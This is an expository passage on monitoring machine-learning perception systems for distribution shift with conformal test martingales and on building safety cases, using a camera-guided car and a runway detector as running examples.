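1. Compute a score for each new image with a fixed function. With labels, this can be the nonconformity score of the true label. Without labels, the score has to come from the image or the detector's output, for example one minus the highest probability the detector gives to any label.
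2. Rank the score among all the scores so far, starting with those of the calibration images. The p-value is the number of larger scores plus a random number between 0 and 1, divided by the total number of scores including the new one. If two of the 99 calibration scores are larger, the p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03.
3. Before seeing each p-value, choose a betting function, which fixes the factor by which the stake will change for every possible p-value. The factors can't be negative, and their average over all p-values from 0 to 1 must be 1.
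4. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by the resulting factor after each image.
5. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm.

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. This limits the chance of a false alarm. Suppose δ is 1% and the gambler stops on reaching 100. The gambler's average final stake is then at least 100 times the probability of an alarm. In a fair game, that average can't exceed the initial stake of 1, so the probability of an alarm is at most 1%. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

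The car's engineers expect fog to raise the scores, which makes the p-values small, so they choose the betting function 0.5/√p. Its average between 0 and 1 is 1, as required. Seven images taken in fog might give these results:

| Image | p-value | Factor | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
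| 6 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 5 | 122 |

The stake passes 100 at the seventh image, and the monitor raises an alarm. No single image would justify an alarm on its own, since one ordinary image in a hundred has a p-value of 0.01 or less. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore distinguishes between finding unusual inputs and testing whether the stream has changed.

On ordinary images the average factor is 1, but most factors are below 1 because rare large gains balance frequent small losses. With this betting function, the stake typically shrinks by about 18% per image. After 100 ordinary images it would be about four billionths, and making up this loss at the table's growth rate would take 28 more foggy images. After 10,000 ordinary images, making up the loss would take about 2,800 foggy images.

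Better strategies keep part of the stake safe. The Simple Jumper divides the stake among five bets of the form 1 + ε(p − ½), with ε = −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, and redistributes a fixed fraction of the money among them before each new image. The bets with negative ε win when scores rise, and those with positive ε win when scores fall. The bet with ε = 0 neither wins nor loses, so there is always some money left to bet when a change comes.

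### When shifted images join the comparison pool

The ranking in step 2 uses all earlier scores, including those from after a shift. If fog is so dense that every new score exceeds all 99 calibration scores, the first foggy image has a p-value below 0.01. By the 99th, half the pool comes from foggy images, and the p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. From about the 210th, the bet 0.5/√p typically loses money again, even though the fog is just as dense. A shift this extreme would trigger an alarm within a few images, but the pool may adapt to a milder shift before the stake has grown enough to trigger one.

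Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the problem with a two-class classifier. They drew 100 examples from the original distribution, then introduced a sudden shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most of the 50 martingales did not detect it. When the data were shifted from the first example, the martingales could not detect the shift, because the shifted examples were exchangeable with one another. Starting the pool with the calibration scores gives the monitor a baseline, but shifted examples still contaminate the pool. The martingales also had difficulty detecting slow drifts, and they responded similarly to a harmless drift and a harmful one.

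In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) avoid contamination by comparing each new score with a fixed reference set. But if the reference scores happen to be unusually low, ordinary images keep ranking high, and the stake can grow without any shift. Their method therefore applies a penalty to every bet, based on how far the reference set could plausibly differ from the true distribution.

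Liu and colleagues explain that the stake can grow only when p-values deviate from 0.5 by more than this margin. A standard margin, wide enough in 95% of cases, is 0.14 with 99 reference scores and 0.04 with 1,000. The remaining 5% adds to the chance of a false alarm, which could be almost 6% instead of 1% if the alarm is set at a stake of 100.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoided the penalty by deriving the exact probability of each possible rank given the ranks so far. With 99 reference scores, the first new score has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the chance that the second will too rises to 2 in 101, because the first result suggests that the reference scores are a little lower than usual. Betting against these changing probabilities keeps the game exactly fair. In all the simulated settings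 that Shaer and colleagues had used, the new method reached 80% detection sooner than theirs.

Kuang and Xia also point out that the usual bets miss a change that spreads scores out in both directions. Small and large p-values both become more common, and their effects cancel in a bet on the average. A bet on the p-values' distance from the middle detects this. Engineers can split the stake equally between the two kinds of bet and add up the results, which keeps the false-alarm guarantee and at worst halves the winnings of the better bet.

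A fixed reference set only partly solves the problem. If shifted scores keep landing at the same ranks, the exact probabilities of those ranks rise, and the bets earn less. With 99 reference scores and a shift present from the start, the 901st image gives only about a tenth as much signal as the first. Kuang and Xia prove that the size of the reference set limits the power of every method that works for any distribution of scores. With few reference scores, even an endless stream isn't enough to tell for certain whether the stream has changed or the reference set was unusual.

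Late shifts are also hard to catch, because losing bets and penalties reduce the stake while nothing is wrong. With the method of Shaer and colleagues, the median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal scores. Liu and colleagues divide the initial money among many gamblers who start at different times, so that some still have their full share when the shift comes. Their method detected shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal scores two to five times as fast as earlier methods. However, if the lifetime chance of a false alarm is limited, the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

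### Shifts that leave the p-values unchanged

Exchangeable data give uniform p-values, but some non-exchangeable data do too. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructs a large shift that no conformal test martingale using a given score can detect. Each data point is an input x and an answer y. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so the expected answer given x is x/2. The score is the probability density of y given x, which depends only on how far y is from x/2.

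Now the means of x and y jump from (0, 0) to (20, 10). The new data don't overlap with the old, but the expected answer is still x/2, with the same spread around it. The scores therefore have the same distribution as before and the p-values stay uniform, so the test can't detect this jump or any other along the line y = x/2. In a simulation with 10,000 examples before the jump and 10,000 after it, the stake did not grow. A much smaller jump, to (2, 2), raises the expected answer to x/2 + 1, and in that simulation the stake exceeded 10²⁵⁵.

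The prediction intervals stayed valid and just as narrow after the jump that the monitor couldn't detect. Average coverage depends only on the scores of the true labels, so if the monitor uses those same scores, a shift it can't detect leaves average coverage unchanged. Coverage for particular groups can still change.

Without labels, the blind spot is more dangerous. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and monitored its highest class probability for each image. He then replaced each digit with a handwritten letter for which the classifier had almost the same confidence. The martingale behaved as if nothing had changed, although every answer was now wrong because the classifier could only output digits. A stream of letters not selected in this way quickly triggered an alarm, so the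 experiment shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. The detector that takes the lorry in fog for a road sign with a probability of 0.97 fails in the same way.

Using several different scores reduces the risk. In the example with two numbers, adding a score that measures how far the pair (x, y) lies from its usual mean makes the jump visible. In theory, the best score for detecting a particular shift is the ratio of the new probability density to the old one, but computing it requires knowing the shift in advance. Monitoring several scores separately requires stricter alarm thresholds to keep the overall chance of a false alarm the same, so each monitor takes longer to detect a shift.

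### Monitoring a model that adapts itself

Some models keep learning after release, and the errors they learn from seem a natural thing to monitor as well. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested this kind of monitoring on models that predict the next 96 values of a time series, such as electricity use or traffic. An added component, the adapter, corrected the forecasts as the true values became known. A martingale computed from the errors triggered protective measures, such as resetting part of the adapter.

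The errors violated exchangeability even when nothing had changed. Two successive forecasts of 96 values share 95 target values, so their scores are nearly the same. In a simulation with no drift and a correct model, the martingale should have raised a false alarm in at most 3 of 60 runs. It did so in 2 or 3 runs, depending on the setting, when each forecast had separate target values, and in 58 or 59 when successive forecasts shared them. Keeping only every 96th score restored the guarantee in this simulation and greatly reduced the alarms on real data.

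The overlap causes alarms even without an adapter. Successive frames from a car's camera overlap similarly, so feeding all of them to a martingale could raise an alarm on an ordinary drive. As with calibration data, spacing the frames out only partly solves this. Engineers could instead use one randomly chosen frame per journey.

Adaptation can cause false alarms and hide real changes. In another simulation, the adapter was still learning how noisy the data were, so its scores rose steadily and raised an alarm in all 60 runs. With the noise estimate fixed, only 1 to 3 runs raised an alarm. The adapter also adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again, while the original model's errors stayed high. Han and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the adapted model with a frozen copy. The copy may also give better forecasts. Under realistic conditions,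 it outperformed the adapter in 29 of 30 comparisons.

### Monitoring harm instead of change

When a car enters a new town, its camera images may change greatly without any loss of coverage, and an alarm would then be useless. In the supply-chain study, the shift detectors raised alarms on every task but did not identify which tasks would lose the most coverage. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the harm directly, such as lost coverage. Their method needs labels for at least some of the new inputs, though the labels can arrive late or in batches.

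Engineers first choose which errors to count, such as prediction sets that miss the true label, and how large an increase in the error rate to tolerate. They compute an upper limit on the original error rate from labelled test data. During operation, they keep updating a lower limit on the average error rate so far, using a formula that makes the limit valid at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

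The guarantee requires independent examples and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it allows the distribution to change in any way. The labelled examples must also represent the inputs the claim is about, so labelled handovers alone are not enough.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on small photographs with three levels of artificial fog. The prediction sets had a target coverage of 90%, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Only the densest fog consistently triggered an alarm. In a test with handwritten digits, the most harmful change was a shift in the digits' position, which hardly affects a person's ability to read them.

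The average error rate since the start responds slowly to late changes. If the error rate was 10% for 10,000 labelled images and then rises to 30%, the average takes more than 3,300 further images to pass 15%. Engineers can start a new test at every image and raise an alarm when any test does, but false alarms will then eventually occur, and the only guarantee is that the average time to the first one is at least 1/δ images. For δ = 1%, that is 100 images, so a practical monitor of this kind needs a much smaller δ.

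In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error. They use labelled data to choose a threshold on this estimate, so that most inputs above it actually have large errors. During operation, the monitor tracks the share of inputs above the threshold. It subtracts the share that were false positives in the labelled data and raises an alarm if the rest has grown too much.

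The limit on false alarms requires that false positives are no more common in use than in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues don't expect this to hold exactly, but found only small violations in their experiments. Even if it holds, the monitor may miss new errors, because errors on inputs for which the second model predicts none don't change the share above the threshold. A monitor that receives only images also can't detect a change in the labels alone, as in the electric scooter example.

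In experiments with artificial shifts in four datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On income predictions from US census data, it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false. For this test, the researchers trained a model on each state's 2014 data and applied it to other states and years. They counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, which partly explains the low detection rate.

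*WATCH* (2025) weights data points so that the martingale adapts to mild changes in the inputs, and raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and labels changes or the inputs move too far from earlier data.

### One probability for a whole proof

A safety proof usually has several assumptions, and a monitor for one of them does not check the others. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) starts from a mathematical proof that a system controlled by a neural network is safe if certain assumptions hold, for example about the system's starting position, movement and sensor errors. A monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, and the method combines these estimates into one probability that the proof applies. If the proof needs two assumptions to hold and the monitors estimate their probabilities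 as 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest combination is the product, 0.72.

For this number to be a good estimate of the probability of safety, several conditions must hold:

- The real system is rarely safe when it behaves in ways that the model used in the proof does not include.
- The assumptions are sufficient for the proof, and the system is rarely safe when they fail.
- Each monitor is calibrated, so that an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases in which its monitor reports 0.8.
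- Among cases with the same combined value, the assumptions hold or fail independently of one another, and the combined value adds no information about an assumption beyond what its own monitor provides.

The system is required to be unsafe when the assumptions fail because low confidence would be a poor predictor of danger if the system were usually safe anyway. Engineers who only want to avoid overstating safety can drop this requirement and the first condition. The assumptions still have to be sufficient for the proof, and the combined monitor must not overstate the probability that they hold.

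Low products are less trustworthy than high ones. If the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the last condition holds, a product of 0.95 guarantees at least a 90% probability that both assumptions hold, but a product of 0.5 guarantees only 25%.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated systems with two assumptions each. The first was an underpowered car that had to gather speed in a valley and reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The proof assumed that the hill was gentle and that the starting position and sensor error were a suitable combination. The hill was steeper than assumed in about half of the 2,002 runs. The second was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. It sometimes started in a bad position, and a fin had a one in three chance of getting stuck.

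The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. Each figure in it is the probability that the monitor gives a random safe case higher confidence than a random unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Monitor | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Position and, for the car, sensor error | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Movement matches the model | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
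| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The product was better than either monitor alone, but only slightly for the underwater vehicle. The Bayesian combination did best for that vehicle, but it needs data from both monitors running together. The product's confidence differed from the actual frequency of safety by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. In the worst range of values, it overstated safety by about 18 points for both vehicles. Calibrating the monitors more cautiously removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but increased the average difference to 31 points. It hardly helped for the car, because one monitor remained overconfident when it reported more than 0.9.

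These results depend on how often the researchers made the assumptions fail. A monitor calibrated on runs in which the fin often gets stuck will report too little confidence in a fleet where this almost never happens. Calibrating the monitors therefore relies on another assumption, that the test runs resemble real use.

To include exchangeability among the monitored assumptions, engineers would have to convert a martingale's stake into the probability of a shift. A stake of 20 is evidence of a shift, but the probability also depends on how common shifts are and how the stake behaves when one occurs. Engineers would need many example streams, with and without shifts, to estimate that probability.

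### When a monitor stays silent

A monitor that never bets keeps its stake at 1 forever, so it satisfies any limit on false alarms but detects nothing. The false-alarm guarantee makes an alarm evidence of a shift. How strongly the absence of an alarm counts as evidence against a shift depends on the monitor's power, which is the probability that it detects a shift of a given kind within a given time.

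Suppose the car's engineers think there is a 10% chance that a harmful shift has occurred. If their monitor detects 48% of such shifts, as in the census experiment, the absence of an alarm lowers that probability only to about 5.5%. If it detects 95% of them, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If it cannot detect the shift at all, the probability stays at 10% however long the monitor runs without an alarm.

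Engineers can estimate the monitor's power by replaying ordinary data, switching to shifted data at a random time, and recording whether and when the monitor raises an alarm. The shifts should include the kinds that would do most harm on the road, especially those where the detector's confidence stays high. Some switches should come after thousands of normal images. Testing only a few shifts leaves considerable doubt, even if the monitor detects them all. For example, a monitor that detects all of 20 independently chosen shifts could still miss up to 14% of shifts of that kind, at 95% confidence.

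The cars keep driving until the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor needs 300 labelled images to detect a shift and the engineers label 100 a day, the fleet relies on an invalid guarantee for three days. A shift that lasts only an hour, such as one caused by fog, can end before the monitor detects it, so the guard still has to check each image as it arrives.

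## Putting the evidence together in a safety case

Held-out tests, simulations, trials and monitors each support a different part of the claim that a guard makes the car safe enough. Engineers combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To write one, they have to state what each piece of evidence is meant to show and what they assume in relying on it.

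### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues build their templates from three elements. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, such as "the car is acceptably safe". Evidence is a fact engineers can point to, such as a result in a test report. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of more specific claims, supports a claim.

Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a guarded detector has three main claims: the detector works as required, the guards detect when the car is about to leave its safe operating region, and the recovery action brings it back. A car could satisfy all three and still be unsafe, for example if the guard fires too late for the brakes to help. The template therefore adds a side claim explaining why the other claims together are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their diagrams for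 brevity, but a real safety case must state and justify them.

A mathematical proof also needs a side claim. If the car's engineers use the proof of conformal prediction to claim at least 90% coverage on the permitted roads, the side claim is that the calibration images are exchangeable with images from those roads.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules for such arguments. Wherever possible, the supporting claims and side claims should logically imply the claim above them. Engineers should also separate what a report records from what they conclude from it. For example, a test report can establish that 905 of 1,000 prediction sets contained the true label. The conclusion that coverage on the road is about 90% is a separate claim, which needs a side claim that the test images are representative of those on the road.

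Good evidence must also be less likely if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging its weight with measures such as this one, in which P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A test on a random split of an image archive has zero weight as evidence for the claim that the archive is exchangeable with images from the road. However many images the test includes, good coverage is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. If the engineers test on labelled images from new journeys instead, they might expect good coverage with a probability of 90% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. The weight is then (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such numbers in most cases, and consider a rough judgement of low, medium or high more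 useful.

### Defeaters and the evidence that answers them

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, and engineers must address it with further evidence. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as 60% coverage on labelled images of fog. The engineers then have to change the guard or limit the claim to clear weather. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as a test set without any fog. A test in fog may be enough to resolve this kind of doubt.

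Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters at workshops with defence staff and outside experts. The table lists six that matter for confidence measures, with the group's suggested responses. The last column gives an example for the car's guard.

| Defeater | Suggested response | Evidence for the car's guard |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence measure not sufficiently validated | Independent review and analysis | Coverage and missed errors on labelled images from new journeys, reviewed by outsiders |
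| Tests do not span the whole permitted region | More tests | Separate results for each condition, including the limits of permitted rain, light and distance |
| Model of the environment not faithful enough to test the guard | Better model, independent review | Scores of true labels in matching real and simulated scenes |
| Detector and guard share causes of failure | Different input data, a different computer, or a justified level of dependence | Share of the detector's errors that the guard catches in each condition |
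| Too little data from trials | Early calculation of the amount needed, longer trials | Enough independent encounters for the claimed failure rate |
| Trials miss critical situations | Deliberate faults based on past incidents, analysis of the test cases | Tests with a blocked lens, glare and known detector errors |

The suggested responses are brief, and engineers can follow some of them without removing the doubt. For example, running "more tests" on images from the same archive would still not cover the untested part of the permitted region.

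Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because testing each component separately cannot reveal them. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two detectors that use different cameras and each find 85% of vehicles. If their failures are independent, both miss about 2% of vehicles (0.15 × 0.15). If they always fail on the same vehicles, both miss 15%. Separate cameras protect against a dirty lens but not against rain, and both detectors may miss a kind of vehicle that was absent from their training data. The engineers therefore have to run the detector and the guard on the same images and count how often both fail.

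Answering one defeater can also create another. If the engineers make the guard more sensitive because it missed errors, it may brake so often that it endangers the traffic behind. Bloomfield and colleagues list guards that intervene too often as a defeater, and recommend analysing the trade-off for the whole system.

Engineers tend to look for evidence that supports their own system. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a second team could write a countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. The second team has the easier task because a single strong defeater is enough. For example, it could refute the claim of 90% coverage in every permitted condition by finding one permitted condition with clearly lower coverage.

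### A runway detector with enlarged boxes

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) studies the first stage of a system that guides a landing aircraft by camera. A detector draws a box around the runway, a second component locates the runway's corners inside the box, and a third calculates the aircraft's position from them. This calculation becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners, so the box has to contain the whole runway.

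Small versions of two YOLO detectors were trained on 11,546 computer-generated images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, and tested on 2,315 images, some generated and some real. The detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on a standard measure that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the runway enough. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, both scores dropped to about 1.

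As in the railway study, conformal prediction can correct this with a margin, set either in pixels or as a share of the box's size. The nonconformity score for each side is the distance by which the runway extends beyond the box there. Zouzou and colleagues chose an error level of 30% and allowed each of the four sides a quarter of it, or 7.5%. The chance that at least one side falls short is then at most 30%, so at least 70% of the enlarged boxes should contain the whole runway. They measured these results:

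| Detector and type of margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side | Average increase in box dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, pixels | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 16% |
| YOLOv5, share of box size | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 13% |
| YOLOv6, pixels | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 13% |
| YOLOv6, share of box size | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 11% |

All four results exceed 70%, which Zouzou and colleagues attribute to the way they divided the error level among the sides. This is plausible, because coverage would be 0.925⁴, or about 73%, if the four sides failed independently, and 92.5% if they always failed together. But since the method can give anything from 70% to 92.5% without a shift, a result of 76% does not rule one out. Coverage might have been 85% without it. Measuring each side separately would be a better check, because each side's coverage should be close to 92.5% without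 a shift.

The averages also combine generated and real images. If a tenth of the test images were real, 76% overall could mean 84% on the generated images and zero on the real ones. Zouzou and colleagues also don't clearly state which images they used for calibration. If they drew the calibration and test images at random from the same mixture, the sampling itself guaranteed exchangeability.

With 70% coverage, up to three boxes in ten could cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for a landing system. For 99.9% coverage, each side of the box could fail in only 0.025% of cases, and the calibration set would need at least 3,999 examples, more than the whole test set contains.

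The study can supply only part of a safety case. The claim in this illustration is that, on permitted approaches, at least 70% of the enlarged boxes contain the whole runway. In the table, "study" marks material from Zouzou and colleagues. Everything else, including all the actions, is illustrative.

| Proof assumption | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration examples are exchangeable with those from real approaches | Study: 74% to 77% coverage on mixed images. Illustrative: coverage on one random image from each of 100 real approaches | Study: no separate result for real images. Illustrative: 100 approaches include little rare weather | Switch to the instrument landing system, recalibrate on real approaches |
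| Calibration images played no part in training | Study: separate training and test sets. Illustrative: an audit of the image lists | Illustrative: the same runway may appear in both sets | Recalibrate on images of unused runways |
| Detector, score and image processing stay the same after calibration | Illustrative: an automatic version check before each flight | Illustrative: a replacement camera may produce different images | Disable the system until engineers have recalibrated it |
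| The method compares each box with the right runway | Study: one labelled runway per image | Study: no test with several runways. Illustrative: airports with parallel runways | Exclude such airports from the permitted approaches |

The first assumption is the hardest to support. With 100 independent approaches and a true coverage of 76%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the test would reveal a drop to 50% but could easily miss a drop to 70%. After each flight, engineers could use the aircraft's recorded position to calculate where the runway should appear in the images. This would give them labels for monitoring coverage without drawing boxes by hand.

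The proof does not address whether the detector finds the runway at all, so the safety case also needs a claim that it does. As with the railway signals, the engineers have to count missed runways separately. They need a rule for what the aircraft does when the detector returns no box, such as breaking off the approach.

### What standards and guidance ask for

Rules for certifying software were developed for programs whose behaviour follows from written instructions. The behaviour of machine learning systems is statistical and depends mainly on data, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Their white paper, written by experts from aerospace, rail and car companies, lists probabilistic assessment among seven main challenges for certification.

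In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) explicitly ask for evidence about assumptions. AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case alongside a machine learning component. Its first version, from February 2021, is voluntary guidance. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

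AMLAS requires engineers to monitor the key assumptions about the system and its environment throughout operation, and to limit the risk if one fails. For example, if a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark. The guidance also mentions statistical checks on inputs and confidence values from the model as possible monitors.

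For formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model has a stated property, AMLAS requires engineers to demonstrate that every assumption about the system and its environment is valid. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same demand for confidence measures. But Hawkins and colleagues include the requirement in AMLAS only as a claim in their argument pattern, without developing the argument for it. A coverage guarantee also differs from the proofs they discuss because it concerns a procedure applied to random data rather than a fixed model, so engineers would have to apply the requirement by analogy.

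UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, applies to road vehicles. Bloomfield and colleagues, who cite the 2019 version (a third edition followed in 2023), group it with standards that set high-level objectives and call for a structured safety case but don't prescribe exactly how to meet the objectives. Under this approach, a developer who relies on a proof would have to defend its assumptions in the safety case, even without a clause about proofs.

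ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in series-production road vehicles. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 and marked it as due for revision in February 2026. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies it to an object detector. The contents list of ISO's draft includes metrics and thresholds, architectural measures and data, all of which matter for guards. These topics leave room for evidence about a proof's assumptions but do not by themselves require it.

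The runway detector would fall under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The second issue of EASA's concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2). In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It opened them to comments for three months, as Unmanned Airspace reported, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. Such proposals do not bind manufacturers until EASA adopts them. EASA's summary describes a general framework for AI trustworthiness and mentions neither uncertainty estimates nor the assumptions behind a proof.

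### One probability or a list of doubts

Someone has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and a single probability that the top claim is true would make that decision easier. This probability expresses confidence in the claim, which is different from the output of a confidence measure. In the runway example, coverage is at least 70% if the proof's assumptions hold. Confidence in the claim is how sure the engineers are that coverage is at least 70%.

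Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate such a probability. Their example was part of a safety case for an advanced general-purpose AI model. The main claim was that the model's developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It depended on seven other claims, three backed by evidence and four side claims, all of which had to be true.

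Barrett and colleagues compared two rules from *Assurance 2.0* for combining confidence in the components. The product rule multiplies the confidences, which is correct if the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence, and subtracts the total from one. This gives a lower limit on the overall confidence however the components depend on one another, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the individual chances. The rule therefore doesn't assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does.

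With illustrative confidence values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three evidence-backed claims, plus values for the side claims, the product rule gave 20% overall confidence and the sum of doubts gave zero. Each component would need about 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall under either rule. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high values, especially for judgements about the future. In the runway example, 95% confidence in each of the four assumptions would give 81% under the product rule and at least 80% under the sum of doubts.

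Assuming independence can make the result too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. If several claims are in doubt mainly because of the same unrepresentative set of images, they tend to be true or false together, so the chance that all of them are true is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. The assumption is dangerous when one component is supposed to make up for another's failure, as a guard does for a detector. If both fail on the same images, multiplying their failure rates understates the risk.

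*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, argues that calculating confidence in a safety case requires reliable confidence values for each part of the argument, and that these values are uncertain and subjective. It recommends qualitative arguments supported by quantitative evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. The reviewers altered examples from the original papers and got implausible results from all 12 methods.

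Bloomfield and Rushby believe that their rules avoid some of these problems, because they check that the argument is logically sound before calculating confidence. In most cases, they still prefer to judge doubts one by one. Under their criterion, engineers have to examine every doubt they have found and be sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They would use numbers mainly for "what if" calculations that show which doubts matter most. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar view after trying to estimate confidence numerically. They found the numbers hard to justify, but thought that trying to estimate them improved the safety case.

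Judging doubts separately also has a weakness, because many small doubts can add up. Seven doubts of 5% each might all look acceptable, yet together they could leave as little as 65% confidence in the claim. Combining them into a single probability accounts for this, but it treats a guess the same as a measurement. In the runway example, the 95% for exchangeability is a guess, whereas the engineers can measure coverage on 100 real approaches.

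For a confidence measure, it therefore makes sense to calculate with quantities that engineers can measure, such as coverage, the share of errors caught and the failure rate in trials. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine some of these with earlier evidence. The possibility that future inputs will differ from the tested ones is better recorded as a written doubt, with the observation that would confirm it and the action that would follow. If engineers also give this doubt a probability, they should check whether the decision changes across a range of values. If the runway system were acceptable with 95% confidence in exchangeability but not with 80%, 100 approaches could hardly settle which figure was justified, and the engineers would need more real flights before approving the system.
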